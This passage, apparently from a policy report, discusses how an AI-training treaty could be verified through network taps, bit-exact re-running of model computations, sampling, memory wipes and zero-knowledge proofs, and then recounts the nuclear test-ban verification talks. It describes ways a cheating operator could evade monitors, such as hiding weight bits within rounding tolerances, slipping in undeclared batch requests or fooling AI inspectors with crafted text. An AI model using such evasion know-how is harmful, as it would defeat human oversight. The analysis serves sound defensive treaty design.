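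A more drastic proposal would build the rule into the hardware. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and would produce inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. A verifier would have much less reason to record the traffic of a cluster that could not train anything. It would still have to confirm that the chips were as limited as the manufacturer claimed, which again means trusting hardware that someone else made. The training chips already in use would need another form of inspection.

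### The clauses still to be written

The size of the monitored unit may be the most important choice. Cankaya suggests that a unit for serving customers could be as small as a few hundred chips, because a model serving customers can run without exchanging much data with other units. The table shows how quickly units of different sizes could complete a banned run without any of the run's internal traffic crossing a tap. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, as in the invented cluster from the earlier examples.

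| Chips in one monitored unit | Units in a 100,000-chip data centre | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 250 | 72 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 1 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Small units would slow a large hidden training run or force its traffic through the taps. But they would also obstruct permitted training, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data freely. A developer would ask for a unit as large as its biggest training run, so the agreement might need separate rules for clusters that train models and clusters that only serve customers.

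A tap on a cluster's links to the outside would capture questions and answers, which inspectors can interpret, at speeds that current equipment can handle. Links between chips carry far more traffic, and it consists of intermediate results that mean little by themselves. Tapping these links would give the verifier a second source of evidence and a view of training inside a large unit. The verifier would probably have to record random samples of the traffic, and any device that added a delay would slow the cluster down.

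Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The MIRI draft prices 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, and the two limits would be $310 million and $31 million. One year of disks, at €22.5 million, would use up most of the $31 million, and keeping the data for five years would cost several times that limit. The disk estimate covers only answers to customers, and nobody has published a good breakdown of the other data entering and leaving an AI data centre. If the total were ten times as large, the disks alone would cost €225 million a year. More efficient storage would lower these costs, but a prover that disliked the scheme could quote the high figures.

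Cankaya leaves open where the verifier should be located. If its staff work abroad, the hashes have to cross the prover's territory, and the prover could block some of them. The taps could regularly sign a summary of all the hashes so far, which would later reveal any that were missing. Alternatively, the verifier could keep equipment or people in or near the data centre to receive the hashes directly. The host government would then have a permanent foreign post beside one of its most valuable laboratories, and would want a say in who worked there, what they could bring in, and who supplied their electricity.

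## Re-running sampled computations

A verifier can use a network tap's hashes only after someone re-runs the work behind them and compares the results. This comparison can now be exact for finished models running on Nvidia chips, but it is harder for training. No government has agreed what should happen when the results differ.

### From a hash to a verdict

In the inspection system that Cankaya proposes, a check has five steps:

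1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a sealed room on the prover's site.
2. The prover supplies the original data, the matching entries from its manifest, and the technical details needed to repeat the work.
3. At least three small clusters receive the same inputs. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each cluster hashes the data again to confirm that they match the commitment.
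4. Each cluster re-executes the work and applies the agreed rules, for instance by checking that the model is on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room and both sides receive a copy. It normally contains only the hashes in question.

Re-running a computation requires fast AI chips, which neither side can fully vet. A simple trusted computer therefore gives the fast machine the inputs but withholds the result the prover claimed, so that a rigged machine has to do the calculation and can't just repeat the expected answer.

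Checking a model against a list is easy, but deciding whether an answer helped somebody commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya would give that job to AI inspectors, which a cleverly worded text might fool. However, the verifier can check old records again with better software, so a cheat has to fool future inspectors as well as current ones.

A prover fails if it can't produce the matching data, so losing the only copy to an ordinary disk failure would count as a violation. A prover that stores a year of traffic on 45,000 hard disks will lose some disks, so the agreement should require spare copies.

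### Origins in the checking of training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposed a procedure of this kind for training. Chips would save part of the model's weights at random moments and record a hash of them. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, with the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could demand the transcript that led to it, and the two sides would test it on a trusted cluster with no outside connection.

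Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only some segments. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data until the next, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. Shavit took this method from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the transcripts. The problem is harder under a treaty, because a cheat has the genuine transcript to work from and may be willing to use more compute on the fake than on the run itself.

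*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that determines the run's random choices, and so cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. Another method relies on a model's tendency to temporarily fit its training data too closely, which helps reveal whether a given example was in that data. The paper's checks caught a wide variety of fakes, including every attack known from research on proof of learning. But a government would look for new attacks. Shavit suggests that the verifier keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing which tests it will face.

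### How many samples to take

The odds work as they did for the auditor's 30 randomly chosen projects. If a share $f$ of the records is illicit and the verifier checks $s$ of them, the probability of finding at least one illicit record is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^s$$

If 1% of the records are illicit, 300 samples give $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 samples work as well for a billion records as for a million. Finding a smaller share takes proportionally more samples:

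| Samples | Chance of finding a 1% share | Chance of finding a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula holds only if the prover commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. It can also fail in other ways:

- **Missing records.** Nobody can sample work that left no record, such as a run on an undeclared cluster.
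- **Records of unequal size.** A hidden training run could occupy a tenth of the chips and send out only a handful of files. Sampling by file would rarely touch it, so the verifier should sample by chip-hour.
- **Weak checks.** If each check recognises only one illicit record in ten, 300 samples find a 1% share with a probability of 26%, not 95%.
- **Rare but serious violations.** Cankaya's example of a 200,000-chip fleet answers about 17 billion requests a day. If just one answer explained how to build a weapon, 300 samples would have a chance of about 1 in 57 million of including it.

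Sampling is therefore suited to rules that a cheat would have to break many times, like a ban on using an unapproved model.

### Why identical work can give different numbers

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software, so even a faithful re-run on different equipment will usually differ slightly from the original.

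The obvious remedy is a tolerance. Shavit's verifier would accept a re-run segment if

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert < \varepsilon$$

where $W$ is the checkpoint that the prover recorded, $W'$ is the one that the verifier obtained, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the parties will excuse. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, honest provers fail because of rounding. A larger one leaves room for cheating. Say the rules accept any value from 0.73160 to 0.73200 for a number with five decimal places. The prover can then choose among 41 values, which is enough to hide five bits of information in every such number. These are the variations that could carry a model's weights out through the gateway.

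### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that nearly all of this noise is predictable. The silicon fixes the order of additions inside a chip's smallest arithmetic units, and this order differs between chip generations. Software sets the order at every higher level, partly according to the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together. Chips also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials. All of these give the same result every time under the same conditions. The only random source in the tests was atomic addition, a type of instruction that lets parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

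In the first experiments, Cankaya rented Nvidia chips and ran language models on two widely used, unmodified programs. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. The results matched to the last bit whenever the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips, and batch size stayed the same. In one series, seven chip variants ran the same prompt ten times each, and every variant reproduced its own results exactly. The H100 and H200 also matched each other, but the A100 and H100 did not. Some compressed models did not reproduce their results because their software used atomic additions. In one case, switching to a different routine fixed this.

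A verifier may not own the same chips as the prover, so Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of the prover's chip. It covers the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values in one of the model's main building blocks. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model on an A100. With a text of 100 tokens on an H100, the program got 38% of the values in one stage wrong, because Nvidia's library switched to a proprietary routine that the program did not cover. The errors disappeared at 250 tokens.

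The prover's chips run at full speed and only have to log the batch size, one extra number per step. An earlier method, which made results independent of batch size, slowed the chips by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports little slowdown with its own version. The verifier's computing needs are also modest. Re-executing 3,200 typical requests a day, enough to find a 0.1% share with 96% probability, would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone. Imitating the chips' rounding takes at least ten times as much computation, so the verifier would need 30 or more processors. With ten times as many requests and much longer texts, the same calculation gives at least 2,750, well above the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's main text.

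Exact matching catches some violations that comparison within a tolerance would miss. When Cankaya repeated A100 work on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding, a falsely declared number format produced a discrepancy 27 times the normal difference between the chips. A falsely declared batch size could not be distinguished from that normal difference, so a prover could have added undeclared requests to every batch without being detected.

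Even an exact match closes only part of this gap. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result for the request under test. To learn what those other requests were, a verifier has to sample whole batches.

### Does it work for training?

Cankaya tested only the running of finished models. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, and it combines results from many chips. Standard software sometimes uses atomic additions for both. Repeatable alternatives exist, and according to Cankaya, leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. So exact re-execution of training is plausible, but these experiments do not demonstrate it. A treaty could require developers to use the repeatable versions, or it would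 need to set a tolerance for differences between the original and re-run results.

The size of the sealed cluster also limits how much can be checked. Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for ten minutes between checkpoints. A sealed cluster of 72 similar chips would need 23 hours to repeat that segment, and about 290 days to repeat 300 of them. Repeating 30 randomly chosen segments would take about a month and, if 10% of all segments were faked, would have a 96% chance of including at least one fake. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the segments, but each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. The parties would have to choose between a bigger sealed cluster, more storage, and a weaker check.

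### Wiping a cluster's memory

Re-execution can show that the sampled work was genuine, but the same chips may also have held a secret model. To address this, the verifier wipes the memory by filling all of it with incompressible random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. If the memory is full of the verifier's data, anything else the chips hold afterwards must have arrived later, and on a tapped cluster the tap would have recorded a hash of it.

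For a group of a few hundred chips, Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory would take tens of minutes and wiping the built-in disks would take hours. A half-hour wipe every week would use 0.3% of the chips' time, and a five-hour wipe would use 3%. A hidden training run would lose its progress at each wipe unless the prover had a copy elsewhere.

A cheating machine could store the verifier's data on a neighbouring server and fetch it when asked. Fetching it takes one or two millionths of a second, about ten times as long as reading local memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably detect the difference. Disconnecting the servers during the wipe would be safer. Amodo Design, the company that compared types of tap, has run experiments on memory wipes for AI inspections. Cankaya describes them as early-stage, so negotiators can't yet rely on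 a wipe, but a larger test would be worthwhile.

### A data centre that both sides verify

Cankaya would put a sealed room inside each of the prover's facilities, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Each room might need only three racks of equipment, but it would have to be guarded, because the verifier's programmable machines would handle model weights there and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

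Harack and colleagues prefer a separate data centre in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect its hardware and monitor it continuously, and in normal operation nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent. The prover would bring its data, and the verifier would bring its tests. The verifier also has reason to keep its material secret, because a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them. Security features in the chips would hide each side's material from the other, and the centre would delete it after the check. If the agreement collapsed, either side could wipe or destroy the computers to stop the host country from seizing their contents.

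One shared centre is easier to guard than dozens of rooms, but the prover has to send its most valuable files abroad. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but say the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They also say that such a centre cannot by itself verify AI systems that use the internet as they work, because these can pass data in and out. Many of today's AI agents use the internet in this way. A government that refused to export its weights would probably find a room on its own soil easier to accept, and the two sides could start with one room at one site.

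### Proof without a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the question of location. It is a mathematical method that lets a prover show that a secret calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data. The prover would produce the proof on its own machines, so the verifier would never handle the data.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that such proofs were impractical at scale, and doubted whether they could answer most questions about AI rules. Cankaya is more hopeful, because random sampling requires few proofs. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Cankaya extrapolates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips, or about 280, which is 0.14% of a 200,000-chip fleet.

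The larger obstacle is accuracy. These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round decimals, so a proof shows only that a calculation nearly identical to the chip's took place. The parties would again need a tolerance. Imitating the chip's rounding inside a proof would solve this, but nobody has worked out how. Standard versions of these proofs also reveal the model's layout, including its number of layers, which a company may want to keep secret.

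### A fault or a violation?

A mismatch in a re-run may come from a flipped bit, an incorrect result from the checking software, poor record-keeping, or cheating. In Cankaya's tests, switching between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. If an engineer forgot to log such an update, every later check could fail.

Cankaya expects an inspection system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At that volume, even a tiny error rate causes trouble. The real rate is still unknown, so the rates in this table are invented:

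| Share of honest checks that fail | False alarms with 1 million checks a day | False alarms with 3,000 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,500 a year | 110 a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 365 a year | 1 a year |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 every 3 years | 1 every 900 years |

Limiting the number of checks would therefore help both sides. With 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would still have a 95% chance of catching a 0.1% violation within a day, and the prover would have far fewer alarms to explain.

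The number of mismatches is more informative than any single mismatch. With an error rate of 1 in a million and 3,000 checks a day, an honest prover would have about one mismatch a year, while a prover that falsified 0.1% of its records would have about three a day. But if the agreement allowed ten mismatches a year, a prover could falsify about one record in 110,000 and stay within the allowance. In the fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, that would be about 150,000 requests a day. The allowance must also limit faults in the verifier's machines, because a rigged machine could leak one bit to its owner each time it failed on purpose.

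Cankaya wants the agreed response to an anomaly to end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but treats the investigation itself as partly political and leaves it open. A workable series might be:

1. **Repeat the check on every cluster.** If a passing fault in the checking equipment caused the mismatch, it will disappear.
2. **Try other settings.** Different chips and software versions leave different patterns of rounding, so the clusters can test whether an unlogged update explains the result. The prover then corrects its records, and the verifier keeps a tally of corrections.
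3. **Take more samples from the same chips and days.** A flipped bit should leave the neighbouring records intact, while a violation on any useful scale should produce more mismatches.
4. **Bring in human assessors.** In a scheme that Harack and colleagues sketch, assessors would see only the material that the prover agreed to show them and would send out a single yes or no for each judgement. Nobody can wipe a person's memory, so they might have to accept a ban on working for AI companies for several years, or in extreme cases live in isolation.
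5. **Refer the case to the two governments**, with a deadline and a list of permitted responses.

Each step should begin only after the previous one has failed to explain the mismatch. Otherwise the verifier could use trivial faults to gain access to secrets. The steps also need deadlines, so that the prover can't delay until the evidence is gone.

Some mismatches will never be explained, especially if a stray fault in the prover's chips corrupted a record months earlier. The agreement could allow a small number of these each year and automatically raise the sampling rate if the prover exceeded that number. The extra samples would soon show whether the problem was widespread, and neither government would have to accuse the other over one bad record.

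## The test ban talks of 1958 to 1963

Negotiators argued over ambiguous readings long before anyone proposed auditing AI. From a distance, an underground nuclear explosion looks much like a small earthquake, so a network that can detect secret tests will also record earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War took seven weeks to agree on such a network. Less than five months later, the United States told the Soviet Union that the network would work far less well than the scientists had thought. The two governments then spent four years bargaining, largely over how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate. The treaty they signed in 1963 still allowed underground tests.

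### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced four delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the conference as, in effect, a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The physicist James Fisk led the Western team, and the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation.

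*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) shows that the two governments had prepared for different kinds of meeting. The Soviet panel included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions but did much to decide the Eastern position. The American diplomats were three junior advisers. Washington instead chose scientists with a balance of opinions on a test ban, which suggests that it didn't expect data alone to settle the questions. The official task was to study whether violations could be detected. Moscow insisted that agreement among the experts would commit governments to stop testing, which Washington firmly rejected.

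The experts soon agreed that they could detect most explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because the only accepted way to tell them from earthquakes was the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. But background vibrations can hide the first movement of a weak signal, so catching smaller explosions requires more stations.

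The delegations proposed three networks. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.

| Proposal | Size of the network | Claimed performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 control posts, plus existing seismic stations | Sufficient, with no yield stated |
| American | About 650 stations | Identifies 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about 10 seismometers, plus 10 ships | Identifies 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

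The experts recommended a network based on the British proposal. At the time, the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave its size as 170 to 180 posts, which matches the British figure once the ships are included.

According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the British plan was a compromise between the other two. Nobody seems to have derived the 5-kiloton figure from the smallest test that would matter militarily. The plan also left a tenth of the larger events unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit those. Soviet experts expected about 20 a year and American experts about 100. The conference ended without settling who would order a visit. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to one, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. (The MIRI draft's consensus rule would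 give a suspected country the same power.)

### One explosion in Nevada

Almost everything the experts knew about detecting underground nuclear tests came from one explosion. In September 1957, the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, in Nevada to find out whether it could test without fallout. The test was not meant to measure how far away others could detect it, and the seismologists who tried to measure this did so voluntarily.

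The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected the Rainier test. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that the same recording contains many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so a seismologist who did not know when to look might well have missed the explosion. In June 1958, a US Senate subcommittee published replies from 35 earth scientists it had asked about detecting underground tests. The scientists disagreed even on how large a signal a given explosion would produce.

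The 5-kiloton claim was therefore an extrapolation from a test a third of that size. Even so, the day after the conference, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report" and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began.

### More earthquakes than expected

The United States held another series of tests, Hardtack II, shortly before the diplomats met on 31 October. Only two of its eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, produced seismic data good enough to assess the network. American seismologists concluded from these data that a station needed a signal three times as strong as the background, not twice, to read the first motion. They also concluded that Rainier's seismic magnitude had been 4.06, not 4.25.

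The second change was smaller than the stated error of 0.4 on either figure, but it mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If an explosion of a given yield makes a weaker signal than expected, more earthquakes resemble it.

On 5 January 1959, the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the network would reach its 90% standard only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, rather than 20 to 100, would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Between 100 and 500 of these earthquakes would be in the Soviet Union and China.

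Rainier's new magnitude cannot by itself explain a thirtyfold increase. American estimates at the time put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes at 100 a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4. At that rate, lowering the magnitude threshold by 0.19 adds only about 60% more earthquakes. Romney's total also depended on the number of earthquakes worldwide and the weakest signal the network could use, and he was too pessimistic about both. He assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above, but Richards and Zavales give about 7,500. He expected the network to work reliably down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but they would put the limit at 3 to 3.5. By the early 1970s, seismologists could distinguish practically every earthquake in the two countries from a 5-kiloton explosion.

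### The big hole

Early in 1959, Albert Latter of RAND presented a way to evade a test ban by exploding bombs in large underground cavities. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes its surroundings and sends strong seismic waves through the ground. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be too low to deform the rock permanently, and much less of the energy would become seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

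A panel advising the White House was less alarmed and thought a cavity could probably make an explosion look ten times smaller. Even by that estimate, a 50-kiloton test could pass for a 5-kiloton one, which would put the network's detection limit far above the figure agreed in Geneva. Soviet officials were outraged and asked why a government serious about an agreement would pay people to invent ways around it. But a verifier has to look for ways around an agreement, because a detection limit that ignores evasion is of little use.

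Latter's calculation left out the difficulty of building such a cavity. American tests with chemical explosives, which ended in March 1960, supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. A later project planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. Romney nevertheless gave Congress a factor of 200 in March 1963. The idea has lasted, although modern networks limit it to small explosions. Corden reports that, according to a 2012 American review, a country cheating with a cavity would have to keep the explosion below one kiloton for the risk of detection to stay under 10%.

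### Technical Working Group 2

In late 1959, the three nuclear powers set up Technical Working Group 2 to examine the new seismic data together. Its work showed that sharing measurements does little to settle disputes when the parties have not agreed how to analyse them.

Much of the dispute concerned which seismic readings to average when calculating an explosion's magnitude. Seismic waves are weak between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from their source, because a layer deep in the Earth spreads them out. The Americans included readings from this "shadow zone", and the Soviet experts left them out. If four stations outside the zone gave a magnitude of 4.8 and two inside it gave 4.2, the average would be 4.6 with all six stations and 4.8 without the two. By the American earthquake counts, about 60% more earthquakes reach 4.6 than reach 4.8, so the lower figure would strengthen the case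 for inspections. Either rule might have worked if seismologists had applied it to earthquakes and explosions alike, but each delegation was defending a rule after it could see what result the rule gave.

The Soviet experts also refused to draw conclusions from the Hardtack records because the seismometers were not the model specified in 1958. This objection was weak, because the Americans had found that their instruments outperformed the specified ones. A better objection was that fewer than 30 of the stations had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

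The physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a test ban, presented the cavity theory with Latter. After several meetings, the Soviet experts accepted it in principle but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. Some British results from small TNT explosions seemed to support the theory. The first major American experiment took place on 17 December, the day before the group broke up. Jacobson and Stein criticise the United States for being poorly prepared, and the Soviet Union even more.

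The delegations then failed to agree on which events inspectors could visit. The Soviet experts wanted inspections only where the signal had positive signs of an explosion. Western experts replied that no such signs were known. They proposed criteria that, by the Soviet account, would have left most recorded events open to inspection. The group agreed on a list of technical improvements, but each of the three delegations stated its conclusions separately.

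### A threshold that neither side understood

In February 1960, the United States proposed to avoid the problem of small explosions by limiting the ban on underground tests to those above seismic magnitude 4.75. In March, the Soviet Union accepted this threshold and a joint research programme, on condition that all sides also suspended smaller tests. The Soviet proposal did not include an inspection quota.

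The Americans believed that magnitude 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons, using the formula

$$m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

where $m$ is the magnitude and $Y$ is the yield in kilotons. Later formulas from Richards and Zavales show what the two governments had nearly agreed to:

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Magnitude of a 5-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1960 | 19 kilotons | 4.4 |
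| Nevada test site, measured by 1981 | About 10 kilotons | 4.5 |
| Main Soviet test site, measured by 1992 | 2.5 kilotons | 5.0 |

The same magnitude limit would have been about four times stricter for the Soviet Union, because the rock there transmits seismic waves better. There was an early hint of this in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in what is now Kyrgyzstan. They reported a signal as strong as that from a 5-kiloton nuclear test under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to accept the claim without details to confirm it. The claim was probably about right, and a jointly measured explosion might have revealed the difference between the sites before anyone proposed a limit.

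### Twenty inspections or three

The bargaining increasingly came down to the number of on-site inspections allowed in the Soviet Union each year:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No number offered |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 proposed before | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The Soviet Union said openly that the number of inspections should be a political decision. The United States linked its first figure to the data. It wanted to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, which it estimated would mean 20 visits a year. By the summer of 1962, better records had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes from 100 to 40 above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to 170 above magnitude 4. The old figures were extrapolated from the records of just two years, 1932 and 1936.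 The Americans now expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75, so inspecting 30% would mean three to five visits, which is closer to the Soviet offer than to the American demand. The comparison isn't exact, because by then the United States had dropped the threshold and wanted to ban smaller explosions too, which would have added unidentified events.

If one of 12 unidentified events in a year were a secret test and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, three visits would have a 25% chance of including the test, and eight would have a 67% chance. If four of the 12 were secret tests, the chances of visiting at least one would rise to 75% and over 99%. The gap in the chance of detection between the two offers was therefore large for a single test and smaller for the series of tests that a new weapon might need.

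These odds assume that inspectors would recognise a test site, which was doubtful. On-site inspection had barely been tried when the governments were negotiating how often to allow it. Investigators who knew exactly where Rainier had exploded took more than two months to find radioactive material.

In late 1962, the negotiators also considered sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", which three American and three Soviet scientists had proposed at a private conference. Officials exchanged proposed sites and measurements of background noise. The United States thought seven stations in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without agreement on the stations or the inspections.

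### The 1963 treaty

The United States had first proposed a simpler treaty in August 1962, banning only tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea. The United States could monitor most of these tests from outside Soviet territory, so the proposal required no control posts or inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it at first because it permitted underground tests, then accepted the idea in July 1963. In Moscow that month, the Americans tried once more for a comprehensive ban. The only seismologist on their delegation asked to meet his Soviet counterparts and was told that they were all away or unavailable.

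The negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Its five articles ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any other test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. They contain nothing about verification, and each side relied on its national technical means. Fallout dropped sharply, but over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

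### Too little science or too much politics?

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of the comprehensive ban to disagreement over the number of on-site inspections. That disagreement was the last obstacle, but it doesn't explain why two nuclear powers could not close a gap of five inspections a year.

One possible answer is that the science was too uncertain. The experts had extrapolated from one small explosion, and the first-motion test they relied on proved very unreliable. Gnome, a 3-kiloton American test in New Mexico in December 1961, is even better evidence of this uncertainty. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, but the true depth was 350 metres, and they also misjudged its position. Under the inspection criteria the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake, and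 inspectors would have searched the wrong area.

A better method of telling earthquakes from explosions came just too late for the Moscow talks. In June 1963, six weeks before the talks, Brune and two colleagues reported that most earthquakes make surface waves five to ten times larger than explosions do when the two produce other waves of similar size. Comparing the two kinds of wave later allowed seismologists to identify nearly all the events that had caused the dispute. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. They also think the network proposed in 1958, which was never built, would have performed about ten times better than that standard.

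Uncertainty explains the collapse of the 1958 agreement fairly well, but it explains what happened afterwards less well. As the data improved, the Americans halved their demand, but the Soviet position hardened. In November 1961, Moscow withdrew its earlier acceptance of control posts with foreign staff, and in 1962 it argued that national technical means were enough. The following winter it offered two or three inspections, a number not based on any published calculation.

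*Science, Diplomacy and Nuclear Dealmaking* (2025), a conference paper, argues that experts' claims about what is technically possible allow governments to leave an unpopular settlement implicit in a treaty's technical terms. The exclusion of underground tests fits this political explanation well. Officially, they were excluded because of problems with verification, but the exclusion also let the weapons laboratories continue their work, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground test programme a condition of their support. The two governments could present the treaty as the most that science allowed, without announcing that they intended to keep testing.

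The United States was also inconsistent about how much certainty it needed. Its officials admitted they would struggle to detect some tests in space, yet they accepted a ban there without inspections. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the participants, report that American officials who doubted a ban was wise found demands for an elaborate control organisation a convenient way to oppose it. The Soviet Union was probably more concerned with secrecy than with seismology, since it resisted any intrusion it could not control.

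The experts may still have been sincere. Soviet scientists conceded that the cavity theory was sound, which hurt their case, and American scientists published the lower earthquake counts, which weakened the argument for inspections. Politics seems to have mainly influenced choices that the data left open, such as which stations to average or how many unidentified events to tolerate. The old earthquake counts and the 1960 formula give about 250 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year at least as large as a 5-kiloton test. The revised counts and the later formula for the Soviet site give about 26, and a range that wide could support almost any number of inspections.

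Better data would have narrowed the range but might not have produced a treaty. Jacobson and Stein think the Soviet Union may never have been willing to accept inspections on its territory. The United States never offered terms generous enough to find out.

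## Joint trials in nuclear test monitoring, 1974 to 1996

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bans underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations worldwide can detect an explosion that large and tell it from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how big each test had been. The dispute lasted until 1990, two years after American and Soviet scientists measured explosions together at each other's test sites. Over the same period, seismologists from both blocs met in Geneva to design and try out a network for monitoring a complete ban, years before their governments agreed to one.

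### Why the limit was 150 kilotons

Seismology had little influence on the choice of a 150-kiloton limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted. Distant stations could have monitored any of the three limits. The highest one interfered least with American weapons programmes. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since very large tests in Nevada damaged Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on a remote Arctic island. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to finish testing bigger warheads.

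Nobody can predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, so the two governments agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause. For calibration, each side would also announce its tests, keep them to designated sites, and tell the other the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct area. From these, the other side could work out how strong a signal an explosion of a given size made there.

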